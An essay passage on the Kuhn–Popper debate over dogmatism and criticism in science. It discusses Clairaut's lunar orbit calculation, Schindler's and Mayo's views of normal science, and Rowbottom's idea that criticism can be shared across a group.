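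The point in the moon's orbit farthest from the earth moves slowly round the sky and returns after about nine years, but eighteenth-century calculations from Newton's laws seemed to give eighteen. Schindler's *Normal Science* also uses this example. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law of gravity. Two years later he carried the calculation further and found that the original law gave the right answer. Clairaut was willing to criticise the foundations of his science, and he also solved the puzzle by working within them. If his colleagues had immediately agreed to abandon the law, they might never have learned that it was consistent with the moon's motion.

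Popper replied in *Normal Science and its Dangers*, where he called Kuhn's criticism the most interesting he had met. He agreed that normal scientists exist but thought they had been badly taught and were a danger to science and even to civilisation. He also allowed for some dogmatism, because scientists who give up a theory at the first difficulty never find out what it can do. Popper conceded more than his tone suggests, because if most scientists rarely question their basic theories, willingness to question them cannot distinguish their daily work from an oracle operator's.

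Schindler thinks both sides have exaggerated the dogmatism. He reads Kuhn's scientists as staying with a theory because it has succeeded and they have no better one, which is a good reason. Mayo (1996) treats normal science as a kind of testing. The researcher with the fat rats, for example, makes a definite guess about their diet that could prove wrong. The Azande also tested their poison, but they kept no record that could show the oracle had succeeded, so they lacked Schindler's reason for trusting it.

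In *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, Rowbottom makes the most helpful suggestion for Popper, which is that a group can be critical even if many of its members are not. Some scientists can defend a theory stubbornly while others attack it. This suits Popper's original idea, since he had described criticism as a shared tradition, and people can share a tradition without having the same temperament. For example, a priest who never doubts Neptune does little harm if the harbour master can publish a record of calm voyages and the captains are free to act on it.
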